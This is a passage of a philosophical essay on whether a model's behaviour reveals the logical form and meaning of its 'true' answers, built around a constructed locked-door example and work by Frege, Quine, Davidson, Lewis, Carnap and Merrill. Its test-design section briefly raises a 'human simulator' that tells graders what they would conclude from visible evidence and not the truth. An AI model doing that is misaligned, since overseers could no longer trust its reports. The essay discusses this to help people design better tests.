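# Whether a model's behaviour reveals the logical structure and meaning of its answers

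## What an answer of "true" can mean

A language model is a program that has been trained on a very large amount of text and answers questions in ordinary sentences. An image classifier sorts pictures under labels such as "dog" or "cat". People test both kinds of system by collecting questions whose answers they already know, putting them to the system and counting how often it gets them right. A system has truth-value correctness on those questions if it answers "true" whenever the designers' sentence is true and "false" whenever it is false.

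Designers usually want more than this from the word "true". They want it to express one particular judgment, its intended meaning, such as that a certain door is locked. But judgments about other things can receive exactly the same marks. With a conventional program, an engineer could read the rule that a programmer wrote. Schubbach argues in *Judging Machines* (2019) that training establishes what a deep learning network does, and that nobody can explain it by pointing to a predefined rule. Such a network computes its answers through many layers of arithmetic, and people can collect as many of those answers as they like.

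It is reasonable to doubt that a machine judges anything, but that doubt does not remove the problem, as Seo (2026) notes in *Unexplainability of Artificial Intelligence Judgments in Kant's Perspective*. When a classifier outputs the number 1 for a picture, people read it as "a dog is present in the image" or "there is a high probability that the image contains a dog", whatever they believe about machine minds. "Judgment" here therefore means only the claim that an output amounts to.

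### Verdicts, extensions and meanings

A verdict is a system's response to a sentence or question: "true", "false" or no answer. A truth condition is the way the world has to be for a sentence to be true. The truth condition of "The door is locked" divides all the possible situations of the door into those where the sentence is true and those where it is false, while a single verdict concerns only one of them.

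A verdict also depends on both the facts and the meaning of the words. The philosopher Quine (1951) pointed out in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that "Brutus killed Caesar" would be false if history had gone differently, and also if "killed" happened to mean "begat". Another sentence he discussed, that the number of planets is nine, was true in 1951 but is false now because astronomers changed the definition of "planet" in 2006, though the planets themselves are the same. So someone who sees a correct verdict can infer the meaning behind it only as far as the facts allow.

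Answers of "true" often give limited help in identifying what a term means. The extension of a general term is the class of all the things the term is true of, and two terms with different meanings can have the same extension. Quine's example is "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney". Perhaps every creature with one organ also has the other, but the first term is about pumping blood and the second is about filtering it. A concept, as used here, is whatever a thinker or a system applies when it sorts things under a general term. Kant, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Theory of Judgment*, took concepts to be, among other things, rules for classifying what we perceive. Two such rules can classify every actual animal the same way. The concepts are then co-extensive, and testing the thinker or system on actual animals won't show which one it is using.

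Quine considered a language with only predicates, "not", "and", "or", "all" and "some". In that language, swapping co-extensive terms, which apply to exactly the same things, never makes a true sentence false, so no question about animals or anything else can reveal a difference in meaning between them. The swap can make a true sentence false only if the language contains a word like "necessarily". "Necessarily, every creature with a heart is a creature with a heart" is true, but it becomes false when "kidney" replaces the second "heart". Quine thought that using such sentences to test for sameness of meaning came close to being circular, because to understand "necessarily" in the required sense, one must already grasp the difference between truths that rest on meaning and truths that rest on fact, which is what needed explaining. He added that sameness of extension is close enough to sameness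 of meaning for most purposes.

### The form of a judgment

A concept alone is neither true nor false. In *Begriffsschrift* (1879), the German logician Gottlob Frege remarked that the idea "house" cannot become a judgment, but the circumstance that there are houses can. Only an arrangement of concepts and objects can be judged true or false, and the logical structure of that arrangement is the judgment form.

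Kant sorted the forms under four headings, with three forms under each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a sentence pattern for every one:

| Heading | Forms |
|---|---|
| Quantity | All Fs are Gs; some Fs are Gs; this F is G |
| Quality | Fs are Gs; no Fs are Gs; Fs are non-Gs |
| Relation | Fs are Gs; if P then Q; Fs are either Gs or Hs |
| Modality | Possibly P; actually P; necessarily P |

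Every judgment has one form from each row. "This apple is red" is singular and affirmative. It is also a plain predication, which Kant calls "categorical", and it claims that something is actually so.

A machine's output seldom comes with these details. Many classifiers end with a function, softmax, that rescales their scores to sum to 1, so a user sees, for example, "dog 37%, cat 63%". Seo argues that this last step makes people treat every output as a judgment of possibility, whatever it was before. The argument is more about readers' habits than about the network, but it shows how easily people can infer an output's logical form from its number format without investigating further.

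Frege distinguished a content from the act of judging it true, a distinction missing from Kant's table. In Frege's notation, a horizontal stroke introduces a content, for example that opposite magnetic poles attract each other. A short vertical stroke at its left end shows that the writer holds the content to be true. Without the vertical stroke, the content is only up for consideration, perhaps so that someone can draw consequences from it and see whether they hold. Bertrand Russell, summarising Frege's later work under the heading *Truth values and Judgment*, listed three elements in a judgment: the recognition of truth, the thought, and the truth-value. A tester who reads "true" on a screen has only the truth-value, but wants to know the thought.

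Frege counted two contents as the same for logical purposes if whatever follows from the first together with other judgments also follows from the second together with those same judgments. "The Greeks defeated the Persians at Plataea" and "The Persians were defeated by the Greeks at Plataea" meet this test, so Frege saw no need to record the difference between them. By this standard, negation and quantity belong to the content. Frege thought Kant's distinctions of relation were merely grammatical, and that "necessarily" was only a hint about the speaker's grounds. His disagreement with Kant matters for machines because whether behaviour reveals "the" form of a judgment depends in part on whose list of forms one has in mind.

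### A constructed example: the locked door

The following case is constructed; nobody has run it. A building has a door with an electronic sensor on the bolt. The sensor keeps a log, guards sometimes file written reports, and the log and the reports together make up the records. A system receives information about the building and gives a verdict on the sentence "The door is locked". Its designers intend the obvious judgment, but at least four candidate judgments deserve a look:

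- J1: The door is locked. This is a plain predication about the door.
- J2: The sensor reads "locked". This too is a plain predication, with a different subject.
- J3: An inspector shown the records would say that the door is locked. This is a conditional, and a claim about somebody's opinion.
- J4: No record says that the door is open. This is a negative existential: it denies that there is a thing of a certain kind.

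J1 and J2 have the same place under all four headings of Kant's table. They differ only in what they are about, so getting a judgment's form right is not enough to get the judgment right.

Frege defined "if B, then A" as false when B is true and A is false, and true in the other three cases. Under this definition, "if an inspector sees the records, she says that the door is locked" is true on every day when no inspector comes. J3 is a stronger claim, about what an inspector would say if she did see the records. Suppose that she trusts the log when nothing contradicts it, believes a written report over the log, and declines to call the door locked when she has no evidence. The results for the four candidates are then as follows.

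| Situation | J1: door is locked | J2: sensor reads "locked" | J3: inspector would say locked | J4: no record says open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Locked, all records in order | true | true | true | true |
| 2. Open, and recorded as open | false | false | false | false |
| 3. Open, but someone has tampered with the sensor so that it reads "locked" | false | true | true | true |
| 4. Locked, sensor dead, no record | true | false | false | true |
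| 5. Open, sensor stuck on "locked", a written report says open | false | true | false | false |

A test set made only of situations 1 and 2 cannot show which of the four judgments a system is making. A system making any one of them would score 100%, even on ten thousand questions.

The other three situations are divergent cases, inputs for which two candidates yield different verdicts. Only the tampered sensor separates the intended judgment from the judgment that no record reads "open". Only the dead sensor separates that negative judgment from the one about the inspector, and only the stuck sensor with the contrary report separates the judgment about the inspector from the one about the sensor. The natural response is to design tests around such cases, but a tester must first think of the rival judgment.

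Divergent cases are also rare in ordinary use. Suppose, for illustration, that the sensor misreports the door once in a thousand checks and that a tester draws 200 checks at random. The chance that the sample contains no misreport is 0.999 to the power 200, or about 82%. The tester would need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of including at least one. Including a misreport helps only if someone checked the door itself. If the person who wrote the answer key copied it from the sensor's log, a system that makes the intended judgment is marked wrong when the sensor misreports, while one that makes the sensor judgment gets full marks. The inspector judgment raises a related worry, because human graders will agree with a system that answers with what a human evaluator would conclude from the visible evidence (a human simulator).

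### Three strengths of agreement

"These two judgments agree" can mean at least three things.

Two candidates agree in the weakest sense if f(x) = g(x) for every input x in the test set, where f(x) and g(x) are their verdicts on x. All four door judgments agree in this sense if the test set contains only situations 1 and 2.

A stronger relation is agreement on all inputs that will ever occur. If the sensor never fails, nobody tampers with it, and the records stay complete for the life of the building, the four judgments will always agree in practice, just as "has a heart" and "has kidneys" are true of the same creatures if every creature that ever lives has both or neither. The building's owner then loses nothing by not knowing which judgment the system makes. But the owner can't know in advance that these conditions will hold, and a perfect test score is weak evidence that they will if the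 testers drew their questions from days when nothing unusual happened.

The strongest form of agreement covers all possible inputs and uses. "Bachelor" and "unmarried man" are the standard example of terms that agree to this degree, since no describable person is one without being the other. Uses include answering yes-or-no questions about the sentence, negating it, putting "necessarily" in front of it, and drawing conclusions from it. For example, given the premise that a locked door keeps visitors out, J1 implies that this door keeps visitors out, but J2 implies nothing about visitors because it only describes a sensor reading. This is Frege's test of content, and it can distinguish the two judgments even when both are true.

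Quine described a philosopher who makes a vague word precise while keeping its clear uses fixed. Two rival definitions may fit those uses equally well and still differ elsewhere. A system's designers are in a very similar situation, with training examples playing the role of the clear uses. But Quine's philosopher may choose either definition, whereas the designers had one judgment in mind and have to hope that the system learned that one.

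Much of the argument about what behaviour shows arises because people have different amounts of behavioural evidence in mind. Someone who says that behaviour reveals meaning may be thinking of every question and follow-up that anyone could ask, while someone who denies it may be thinking of a benchmark score, and they can both be right. Even after clearing this up, people can still disagree about whether two judgments that agree on every possible input and use differ at all. They do not differ by Frege's test, but someone who thinks that how an answer is reached matters will say that they still might.

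### The question and four views of it

There are four main views on whether a system's behaviour can show both the logical form of the judgment it is making and what that judgment is about.

The first view is that a system's behaviour reveals the logical structure of its judgment if the system handles a sentence correctly in negations, conditionals and inferences over a wide enough range of cases.

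On the second view, behaviour does not reveal the structure, because the same verdicts fit judgments of several forms. Seo describes a classifier that must label each picture as a car, a dog or a cat. When it answers "dog", it might be judging that the picture shows a dog, or it might have no grasp of what a dog is and be judging that the picture shows neither a car nor a cat, so "dog" is the only label left. Both methods give the same verdicts on pictures of those three things. Seo calls such learning quite common but does not measure how often it happens, so the case shows only that it is possible.

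On a third view, facts outside the system determine what its answer means. These include what people use its words to stand for and what its training connected those words to.

On the fourth view, a system's internal processing determines what its answer of "true" means, so two systems that give the same verdicts can be making different judgments because they compute those verdicts differently.

These views are more compatible than they sound. Someone could hold both that a system's inferences reveal that its judgment is a plain predication and that only the system's connections to the world make that judgment about the door rather than the sensor.

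## The view that behaviour reveals logical structure

People who hold that behaviour reveals logical structure argue from how a model's answers relate to each other. A single answer of "true" to "The door is locked" has no parts to inspect. But if the model also judges "The door is not locked" and "The door is locked and the light is on", those answers must relate to the first in specific ways for "not" and "and" to have their usual meanings.

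### Quine's tests for "not", "and" and "or"

Quine set out the basic tests in section 13 of *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist studying a language that nobody has translated before. The linguist can utter a sentence in front of a speaker and see whether the speaker assents to it or dissents from it. That is enough to identify three logical words:

- An expression is negation if adding it to any short sentence that the speaker accepts produces one that the speaker rejects, and the other way round.
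- It is conjunction ("and") if the speaker assents to the compound in exactly the cases where he assents to both parts.
- It is alternation ("or") if the speaker dissents from the compound in exactly the cases where he dissents from both parts.

The parts have to be short because people get lost in long sentences, so a wrong answer to a long one may show only that the person was confused.

In this constructed example, P and Q are two short sentences, and the linguist wants to translate the expressions "zu", "ka" and "mo".

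| P | Q | zu P | P ka Q | P mo Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| assent | assent | dissent | assent | assent |
| assent | dissent | dissent | dissent | assent |
| dissent | assent | assent | dissent | assent |
| dissent | dissent | assent | dissent | dissent |

By Quine's tests, "zu" is "not", "ka" is "and" and "mo" is "or". There are sixteen ways to fill a column of four cells with assents and dissents, and the four rows leave only one for each two-part expression. If the linguist had seen only the top and bottom rows, "ka" and "mo" would have looked the same, because the same four patterns would fit both.

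Quine thought that once an expression passes one of these tests, there is nothing more to ask about how to understand it. He used this to dismiss reports of peoples who accept contradictions. Anyone who assents to "p and not p" must, by the test for "and", assent to both halves, but by the test for "not" he can't assent to both. So the translator has picked the wrong words for "and" or "not". Quine's general maxim was that a startlingly false assertion probably comes from a hidden difference in language. The maxim needs more care with a language model, which may affirm a contradiction by mistake.

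Quine did not extend the tests to "all" and "some". Whether "All Fs are Gs" is true depends on which objects F and G apply to, and he argued that assent and dissent do not settle which objects those are. This matters for the locked door because one candidate judgment, that no record says the door is open, is a negative existential. The tests can still help indirectly. If a system's verdict on "The door is locked" is always the opposite of its verdict on "Some record says that the door is open", it is treating the first sentence as the negation of the second. A system that judges the door itself, and knows about the tampered sensor, will break this pattern by rejecting both sentences.

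### Speakers who abstain

People often decline to give a verdict, and so do many AI systems. In *The Roots of Reference* (1974), Quine added abstention as a third verdict. Negation is still simple, as someone who abstains on P also abstains on "not P". The table for "P and Q" has a gap:

| | Assent to Q | Abstain on Q | Dissent from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assent to P** | assent | abstain | dissent |
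| **Abstain on P** | abstain | **undecided: abstain or dissent** | dissent |
| **Dissent from P** | dissent | dissent | dissent |

Suppose a coin lies under a cup. You would abstain on "It shows heads" and on "It shows tails", but you would reject "It shows heads and it shows tails". If two coins lay under separate cups, you would abstain on "The left one shows heads", on "The right one shows heads" and on their conjunction. The verdicts on the two conjunctions differ even though the verdicts on their parts are the same. "Or" raises a similar problem, because you would accept that the single coin shows heads or tails without accepting either part.

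The 1960 tests still hold in these examples. Nobody assents to a conjunction without assenting to its parts, or dissents from an alternation without dissenting from its parts. But a tester can no longer work out the right verdict on a compound just from the verdicts on its parts, and also has to know how the parts are related.

Degrees of confidence cause a worse problem. Suppose a system answers "true" when it gives a sentence a probability above 0.9, and otherwise abstains or answers "false". Suppose it also gives two unrelated sentences a probability of 0.92 each. Their conjunction has a probability of 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.85, so the system accepts each sentence but not their conjunction. It fails Quine's test for "and" even though its probabilities are what the ordinary meaning of "and" requires.

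### Interpreting a whole pattern of behaviour

Quine's tests apply to one expression at a time, but the American philosopher Donald Davidson wanted to interpret a speaker's whole language together, starting from no knowledge of it. He called this radical interpretation. For evidence, he used which sentences the speaker holds true and in what circumstances. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that an interpreter can know that someone holds a sentence true without knowing which truth the speaker takes it to express.

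A person's verdict on a sentence depends on two unknowns, what the sentence means and what the person believes. A guard who calls an open door "locked" may be using the word oddly or be wrong about the door. Davidson (1974) concluded in *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* that a theory has to supply the meanings and some of the beliefs at the same time.

Davidson relied on a principle of charity to stop the interpreter from picking any convenient pair of meanings and beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into coherence, which means finding the speaker mostly consistent, and correspondence, which means finding him mostly right about his surroundings. The interpreter relies mainly on coherence to identify logical form. In the procedure Davidson described in 1973, the interpreter fits his own logic onto the foreign language as a whole before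 working out what its predicates are about.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, posed a larger problem. Given all the physical facts about a man called Karl, what does Karl believe, want and mean? Lewis was asking how the physical facts settle the answer, and only pretending to ask how an investigator could find it out. He proposed six constraints:

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
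| Charity | Karl believes and wants what, in our opinion, he should, allowing for his evidence and training |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for the way his body moves |
| Truthfulness | He tries to utter sentences only when their truth conditions hold, and expects the same of others |
| Generativity | Finite and fairly simple rules yield the truth conditions of all his sentences |
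| Manifestation | His beliefs, put in his own language, normally show in what he is disposed to say |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether he words them or we do |

A speaker can understand an unlimited number of sentences, so no one could list their truth conditions separately. Anyone building a finite theory of those conditions has to identify recurring parts, such as "not" and "and", and assign each the same contribution to truth conditions wherever it occurs. The logical structure of a sentence is then whatever structure the best theory of all the speaker's sentences requires it to have.

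The same constraints could separate two of the door judgments. Suppose a system receives only the sensor's log, someone has tampered with the sensor, and the system answers "true" although the door is open. It may mean that the door is locked and be mistaken, or it may mean that the sensor reads "locked" and be right. A crude principle of charity, which counts true beliefs, favours the interpretation about the sensor. Lewis preferred a version that ascribes to Karl the errors we would have made on his evidence. Anyone relying on that log would have made this error, so Lewis's version leaves the interpretation about the door open. The interpreter therefore needs to observe more of the system's behaviour. If the system sees a photograph of the open door and withdraws its answer, while still accepting that the sensor reads "locked", it probably meant the door. If it keeps its answer, the interpretation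 about the sensor is the better guess.

One can object that an interpreter who is free to adjust beliefs and desires can make any behaviour look reasonable. For example, the system that stands by its answer might mean the door after all, but distrust photographs. But then it should distrust other photographs too, which a tester can check. A simpler interpretation is also better than one that needs a new excuse for each answer. This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, though it doesn't guarantee that only one interpretation will remain. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the tradition as concluding that there is never one uniquely correct interpretation.

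Lewis's version also gives less support to purely behavioural tests than it may seem to. The physical facts he starts from cover every part of Karl's body, so he could treat two systems with the same outputs but different internal workings as different cases. In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), he added that his statement of the problem was "unduly individualistic", since Karl belongs to a kind whose other members also matter. It is hard to say whether a language model's kind would be copies of the same model, other models, or the people whose writing it learned from.

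### Meaning as inferential role

Another way to connect meaning with behaviour is to look at how a speaker moves from one sentence to another. On the inferential-role view, to mean "and" by a word is to follow its introduction and elimination rules. An introduction rule covers inferences to sentences containing the word, and an elimination rule covers inferences from them. The rules for "and" are:

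- Introduction: from A and B separately, infer "A and B".
- Elimination: from "A and B", infer A, and likewise infer B.

"If" works in a similar way. A speaker who can derive B by assuming A may infer "if A then B", and a speaker who accepts both "if A then B" and A may infer B.

These rules explain the undecided cell in Quine's table. From "The coin shows heads and it shows tails", you can infer that the coin shows heads, and so that it doesn't show tails. This contradicts the other half, so you reject the whole sentence. If the two halves are about different coins, there is no such contradiction, and you abstain. The rules for "and" are the same in both cases, but the sentences it joins have different consequences.

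Not every pair of rules gives a word a meaning. The logician Arthur Prior made this point in 1960 with an invented word, "tonk". Its introduction rule lets a speaker infer "A tonk B" from A, and its elimination rule lets a speaker infer B from "A tonk B". Anyone who followed both could infer any sentence from any other. Nuel Belnap replied in 1962 that the rules for a new word must not allow new inferences between sentences that lack the word. "And" meets this condition, because its elimination rule lets a speaker infer from "A and B" only A and B, which were both needed to introduce it.

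This view appeals to testers because a system can display inferences, such as the one about visitors that separates the door judgment from the sensor judgment. However, a few correct inferences do not establish that the system will follow the rules everywhere. Critics also point out that the usual rules fit some non-standard assignments of truth-values, and some critics say that outputs can follow every rule and still lack meaning.

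### What a learner can recover from equivalences

Mathematical work has made parts of this debate more exact. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied a learner that can only ask an oracle whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and the oracle always answers correctly. The idea comes from computer code. Programmers write checks such as "assert x == 3" and expect them to pass, so a large collection of code contains many true equations.

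The learner has to turn each expression into a stored representation. A second program, which cannot consult the oracle, then receives two representations and a context, and has to decide whether the two expressions have the same value in that context. If the second program always succeeds, the learner has "emulated" the language.

Emulation is possible if the language is strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. For example, in ordinary arithmetic "2+6" is 8 wherever it occurs. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals "2+6", and stores the position of the first match. The search must end because "2+6" is itself on the list. "4+4" and "8" get the same position as "2+6", and "7" gets a different one. The positions therefore show which expressions have the same value, though a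 position could stand for anything.

Every such learner fails on some languages in which meaning depends on context. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages containing a function, leq(), which is true when a number n in the surrounding program is less than a fixed number M. The learner is not given M, which may be infinite. Suppose that M is infinite and that the learner compares leq() with "True" for various values of n, the largest being 1,000, before it stops. The oracle answers "same" every time, as it would if M were 1,001, so the learner stores the same representations in both cases. But when n is 5,000, leq() is true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,001, and the second program cannot distinguish the two cases.

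The proof covers artificial languages, and the 2021 paper offers only an informal version for English. The proof also requires the learner to stop asking questions before it sees the context. If the learner could then query the oracle with n = 5,000, it would have the answer immediately. A known upper limit on n also helps a great deal. If n never exceeds a million, about 20 well-chosen questions are enough to find where leq() changes, or to establish that it doesn't. Without such a limit, the learner is like a tester with two candidate judgments that have agreed so far but may still differ on an untested case.

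### Reading entailment from sentence probabilities

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) asked whether this relation is reflected in how often people write one sentence after another. Their ideal language model assigns every text its exact probability. These probabilities are outputs, so inferring entailment from them is, in a broad sense, inferring it from behaviour.

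The simplest version assumes that speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Then x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx), where p(xy) is the probability that a text starts with x and continues with y. A constructed example shows why. John is equally likely to have no cats, one cat or two cats. A speaker who knows how many he has can say "no cats", "at least one" or "at least two", or can stop. If John has two cats, the speaker has three truthful options, counting stopping, and otherwise the speaker has two.

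- The probability of "at least two" followed by "at least one" is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27. The probability of "at least two" twice is also 1/27. The two are equal, so "at least two" entails "at least one".
- The probability of "at least one" followed by "at least two" is 1/27. The probability of "at least one" twice is 1/27 + (1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2) = 13/108, because a speaker could also say it twice if John had one cat. The two differ, so "at least one" does not entail "at least two".

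Real people don't pick true sentences at random. The paper's main theorem therefore assumes speakers modelled on the work of the philosopher Paul Grice, who try to be informative and brief. The probability that a speaker with beliefs w produces a text z is proportional to exp(αI(z; w) − c(z)). Here I is the information that the text gives a listener about w, c is the cost of producing it, for example its length, and α is the weight that the speaker puts on information. For these speakers, x entails y exactly when

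p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of the text. The left side compares adding y after x with stopping after x. The right side does the same for saying y twice, which gives the listener nothing new. If y is just as useless after x, then x must already have contained it.

The theorem assumes a listener who takes in everything at the first hearing, so repetition never helps. A later correction added that the equation can also hold when y almost contradicts x, which would wrongly indicate entailment. The test also requires exact probabilities. Merrill and colleagues estimated that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting sentences in a corpus would take about 10^10 sentences, roughly the number in the training data of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Ten-word sentences would take about 10^17. In a simulation with three possible worlds and seven utterances,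 the test separated entailed pairs from others better than chance, and it worked better with probabilities from a simple language model than with raw counts.

The 2022 paper also proves, more broadly, that exact probabilities determine every relation of meaning, provided that any two possible meanings differ in their effect on the probability of some text. The proof gives no method for finding these relations. It is also unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that behaviour reveals meaning, because the condition it assumes is more or less what they deny.

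Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using pairs of sentences that already had entailment labels. They took logarithms of the equation to get a score that should be near zero for entailed pairs and higher for the rest. On the general collections of sentence pairs, the score predicted entailment well above chance, but in the opposite direction from the theory, with entailed pairs scoring higher. It tended to predict entailment better for models that were better at predicting text. Pairs that depended on "and" and "or" mostly followed the original theory, while pairs that depended on "all" and "some" showed the reversed pattern.

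The likely reason is that people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. The 2024 study found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences in books, news, reviews and other text followed logically from the five sentences before them. If speakers always avoided redundancy, the rate would be on the order of 1 in 100,000. About 44% of the examples were repetitions, and about 36% were summaries or conclusions. Allowing for listeners who miss things did not restore the predicted direction. Allowing for explanations, where the writer gives details and then states what they add up to, might restore it, but Merrill and colleagues could not yet say why "and" and "or" behave differently. They also did not rule out that errors in the models' probabilities cause the reversal.

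I think this result supports the view less than "well above chance" suggests. The probabilities did carry information about entailment, but the researchers used labels from outside the models to learn which way to read them. Someone with only the outputs and the 2022 theorem would have ranked most of the general collections the wrong way round.

### What the view needs

The view relies on verdicts on compound sentences, which some systems never give. Nobody can ask Seo's picture classifier whether a picture shows "not a dog" or "a dog or a cat", so Quine's tests can't settle which judgment its "dog" expresses. Language models accept compounds of every kind, so they provide much more of the evidence the view requires.

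The tester also has to know which output is assent. If the linguist in the constructed example had mistaken every assent for a dissent and vice versa, "zu" would still pass the test for "not", but "ka" would pass the test for "or" and "mo" the test for "and". The linguist could not detect the mistake from the table. Ordinary conversation with a language model would probably expose it soon, but if a system outputs only 1 or 0, the tester depends on a correct record of which number means "true".

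Finally, the arguments above require a reasonable speaker, but they differ on who that is. For Davidson and Lewis, it is the one being interpreted, who must have mostly consistent beliefs and act on them. In the entailment theorem, it is the people who wrote the training text, and the model only has to reproduce how often they write things. Those frequencies average over writers who believe different things, so the model could match them perfectly without having a consistent set of beliefs of its own. A tester could then recover what "locked" entails in the writers' language and still not know what judgment, if any, the model was making when it answered "true".

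## The view that verdicts leave the logic open

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap showed in *Formalization of Logic* (1943) that every inference a speaker makes can be correct by the standards of ordinary logic while "not" and "or" have the wrong truth tables. This is a problem for the inferential-role view, which holds that a speaker who follows the introduction and elimination rules for "not" and "or" means by those words what everyone else means.

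### Carnap's two valuations

A valuation gives every sentence of a language the value "true" or "false". A normal valuation follows the truth tables for "not", "and" and "or" when it gives values to compound sentences, but not every valuation is normal. An inference is classically valid if no normal valuation makes its premises true and its conclusion false. Carnap asked which valuations, normal or not, never make the premises of a classically valid inference true and its conclusion false.

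One abnormal valuation makes every sentence true, including both P and not-P. It still violates no inference, valid or invalid, because a valuation violates an inference only when it makes the premises true and the conclusion false.

Another makes only the tautologies true, that is, the sentences that come out true on every row of their truth tables, such as "P or not-P". The proof that it respects every valid inference takes four steps:

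1. Suppose that it makes all the premises of a valid inference true.
2. Then the premises are all tautologies, so they are true on every row.
3. Because the inference is valid, its conclusion is true on every row where the premises are true, which here means every row.
4. So the conclusion is a tautology too, and the valuation makes it true.

"The door is locked" and "The door is not locked" are both false on this valuation because neither is a tautology. "The door is locked or the door is not locked" is a tautology, so it is true.

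No sensible system would call everything false except tautologies, but the proof also covers more realistic cases. Suppose a system counts a sentence as true if the building's records logically imply it, and as false otherwise. The records also imply whatever follows from the sentences they imply, so this system's inferences are as good as anyone's. As long as the records settle whether the door is locked, "not" behaves normally in sentences about the lock. Once the sensor is dead and nobody has filed a report, the system counts both "The door is locked" and its negation as false, but still counts "locked or not locked" as true. The system's inferences alone would never show that its "true" means "the records imply it".

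The rules of inference fix the whole truth table for "and". Under any valuation that respects valid inference, the elimination rule makes both parts true whenever the conjunction is true, and the introduction rule makes the conjunction true whenever both parts are. The tables for "or" and "not" are only partly constrained. *On rules of inference and the meanings of logical constants* (Raatikainen, 2008) shows that an "or" sentence with at least one true part must be true, but that the rules leave open the row where both parts are false, as well as both rows for "not". *Compositionality Solves Carnap's Problem* (Bonnay and Westerståhl, 2016) reports that Carnap found this difference between "and" and "or" alarming.

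A tester who can ask for verdicts has more evidence than one who sees only inferences. Quine's test for negation would detect a speaker who accepts both P and not-P, or rejects both. Carnap's result counts against the claim that inference alone gives "not" and "or" their meanings. The replies to Carnap all add something to inference, and whether they apply to a machine depends on whether its behaviour includes what they add.

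### Rules for saying no

Carnap's own remedy for the all-true valuation was to add rules of refutation, as *A Meta-Logic of Inference Rules* (2014) recounts. Timothy Smiley in *Rejection* (1996) and Ian Rumfitt in *"Yes" and "No"* (2000) developed this into logics in which speakers reject sentences as well as assert them. Incurvati and Smith (2009), in *Rejection and valuations*, present a version that writes +P for answering "yes" to P and −P for answering "no". The rules for "and" are the usual ones with plus signs added. For the two troublesome words they are:

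- Negation: from −P, infer +(not-P), and from +(not-P), infer −P.
- Disjunction: from −P and −Q, infer −(P or Q), and from −(P or Q), infer −P and infer −Q.

A "yes" is correct if the sentence is true, and a "no" is correct if it is false. On the valuation that makes every sentence true, "yes" to not-P is correct but "no" to P is incorrect, so the inference from the first to the second fails. On the valuation that makes only tautologies true, it is correct to say "no" to "The door is locked" and "no" to its negation, but incorrect to say "no" to their disjunction, so the disjunction rule fails. Since each abnormal valuation violates a rule, both are excluded.

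Julien Murzi and Ole Hjortland objected in 2009 that Carnap's trick also works on signed sentences. If a valuation may make every sentence true, another may make every signed sentence correct, and then all the new rules hold. Incurvati and Smith reply that "yes" and "no" already have a use before anyone introduces "not". The two signs express attitudes that nobody can hold towards the same content at once, so an interpreter can't suppose that both answers are correct.

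This reply works only if the incompatibility lies in what speakers do. Raatikainen shows that adding it as a written principle doesn't help. The principle "A is false if and only if A is not true" contains "not", the word in dispute. If "A is true" amounts to A, and "A is false" to not-A, the principle becomes "not-A if and only if not-A", which a speaker can accept whatever "not" means.

A language model can say "false", but this may not supply the missing behaviour, because its "false" may be weaker than a rejection. People sometimes say "no" to a claim only because they aren't prepared to accept it, without accepting its negation. Suppose the earlier system, which answers "true" only above a probability of 0.9, can't abstain. Asked about a fair coin under a cup, it answers "false" to both "It shows heads" and "It doesn't show heads", but "true" to "It shows heads or it doesn't". These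 answers fit the pattern of the tautologies-only valuation, and an ordinary threshold produces them. If the system could also answer "no answer", it could do so for the coin and keep "false" for sentences it rejects. Forcing a choice between two outputs therefore loses some of the evidence about what "not" means in the system's answers.

Frege argued, as *Weak Rejection* recalls, that rejecting a claim is just asserting its negation, so a separate sign for rejection is superfluous. If he was right, the rules for "no" depend on the negation they are supposed to explain. Incurvati and Smith answer the question in their title, *Is 'no' a force-indicator? Sometimes, possibly*. A tester doesn't need to settle this to check whether a system answers "no" to P exactly when it answers "yes" to not-P. A system that does so across many kinds of sentence is using "not" in the normal way in those cases.

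### Rules with several conclusions

Carnap ruled out the tautologies-only valuation by letting an inference have more than one conclusion. From "P or Q", a speaker may infer the list "P, Q", meaning that if the premise is true, at least one item on the list is true. The tautologies-only valuation breaks this rule because it makes "P or not-P" true but both P and not-P false. Ruling out the all-true valuation requires another rule, which allows an inference from P and not-P to an empty list. The all-true valuation breaks that rule because it makes both premises true, and an empty list has no true item.

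Nobody argues from premises to a list of conclusions outside logic books. Bonnay and Westerståhl suspect that this format already assumes "or", because a reader has to understand the list as "at least one of these". Restall (2019), in *Assertions, Denials, Questions, Answers & the Common Ground*, avoids lists altogether by reading a valid inference from the sentences X to the sentences Y as an instruction not to assert everything in X while denying everything in Y. Someone who asserts "P or Q" but denies P and denies Q breaks the instruction for "or". A tester can check a model for this with three questions, but the evidence then comes from the model's denials, so allowing several conclusions adds nothing that rules for rejection didn't already provide.

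### Compositionality

Bonnay and Westerståhl keep the rules of inference unchanged and restrict the valuations. Their main restriction is compositionality, the principle that the value of a compound depends only on the values of its parts and how they are combined. They argue that this principle is the best available explanation of how people learn a language with an unlimited number of sentences. They also require that the language contain at least one false sentence.

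These two assumptions restore the missing row for "or". Suppose P and Q are both false. By compositionality, "P or Q" has the same value as "P or P", because P and Q have the same value. P follows from "P or P", so if "P or P" were true, P would be true. Since P is false, "P or P" is false, and so is "P or Q".

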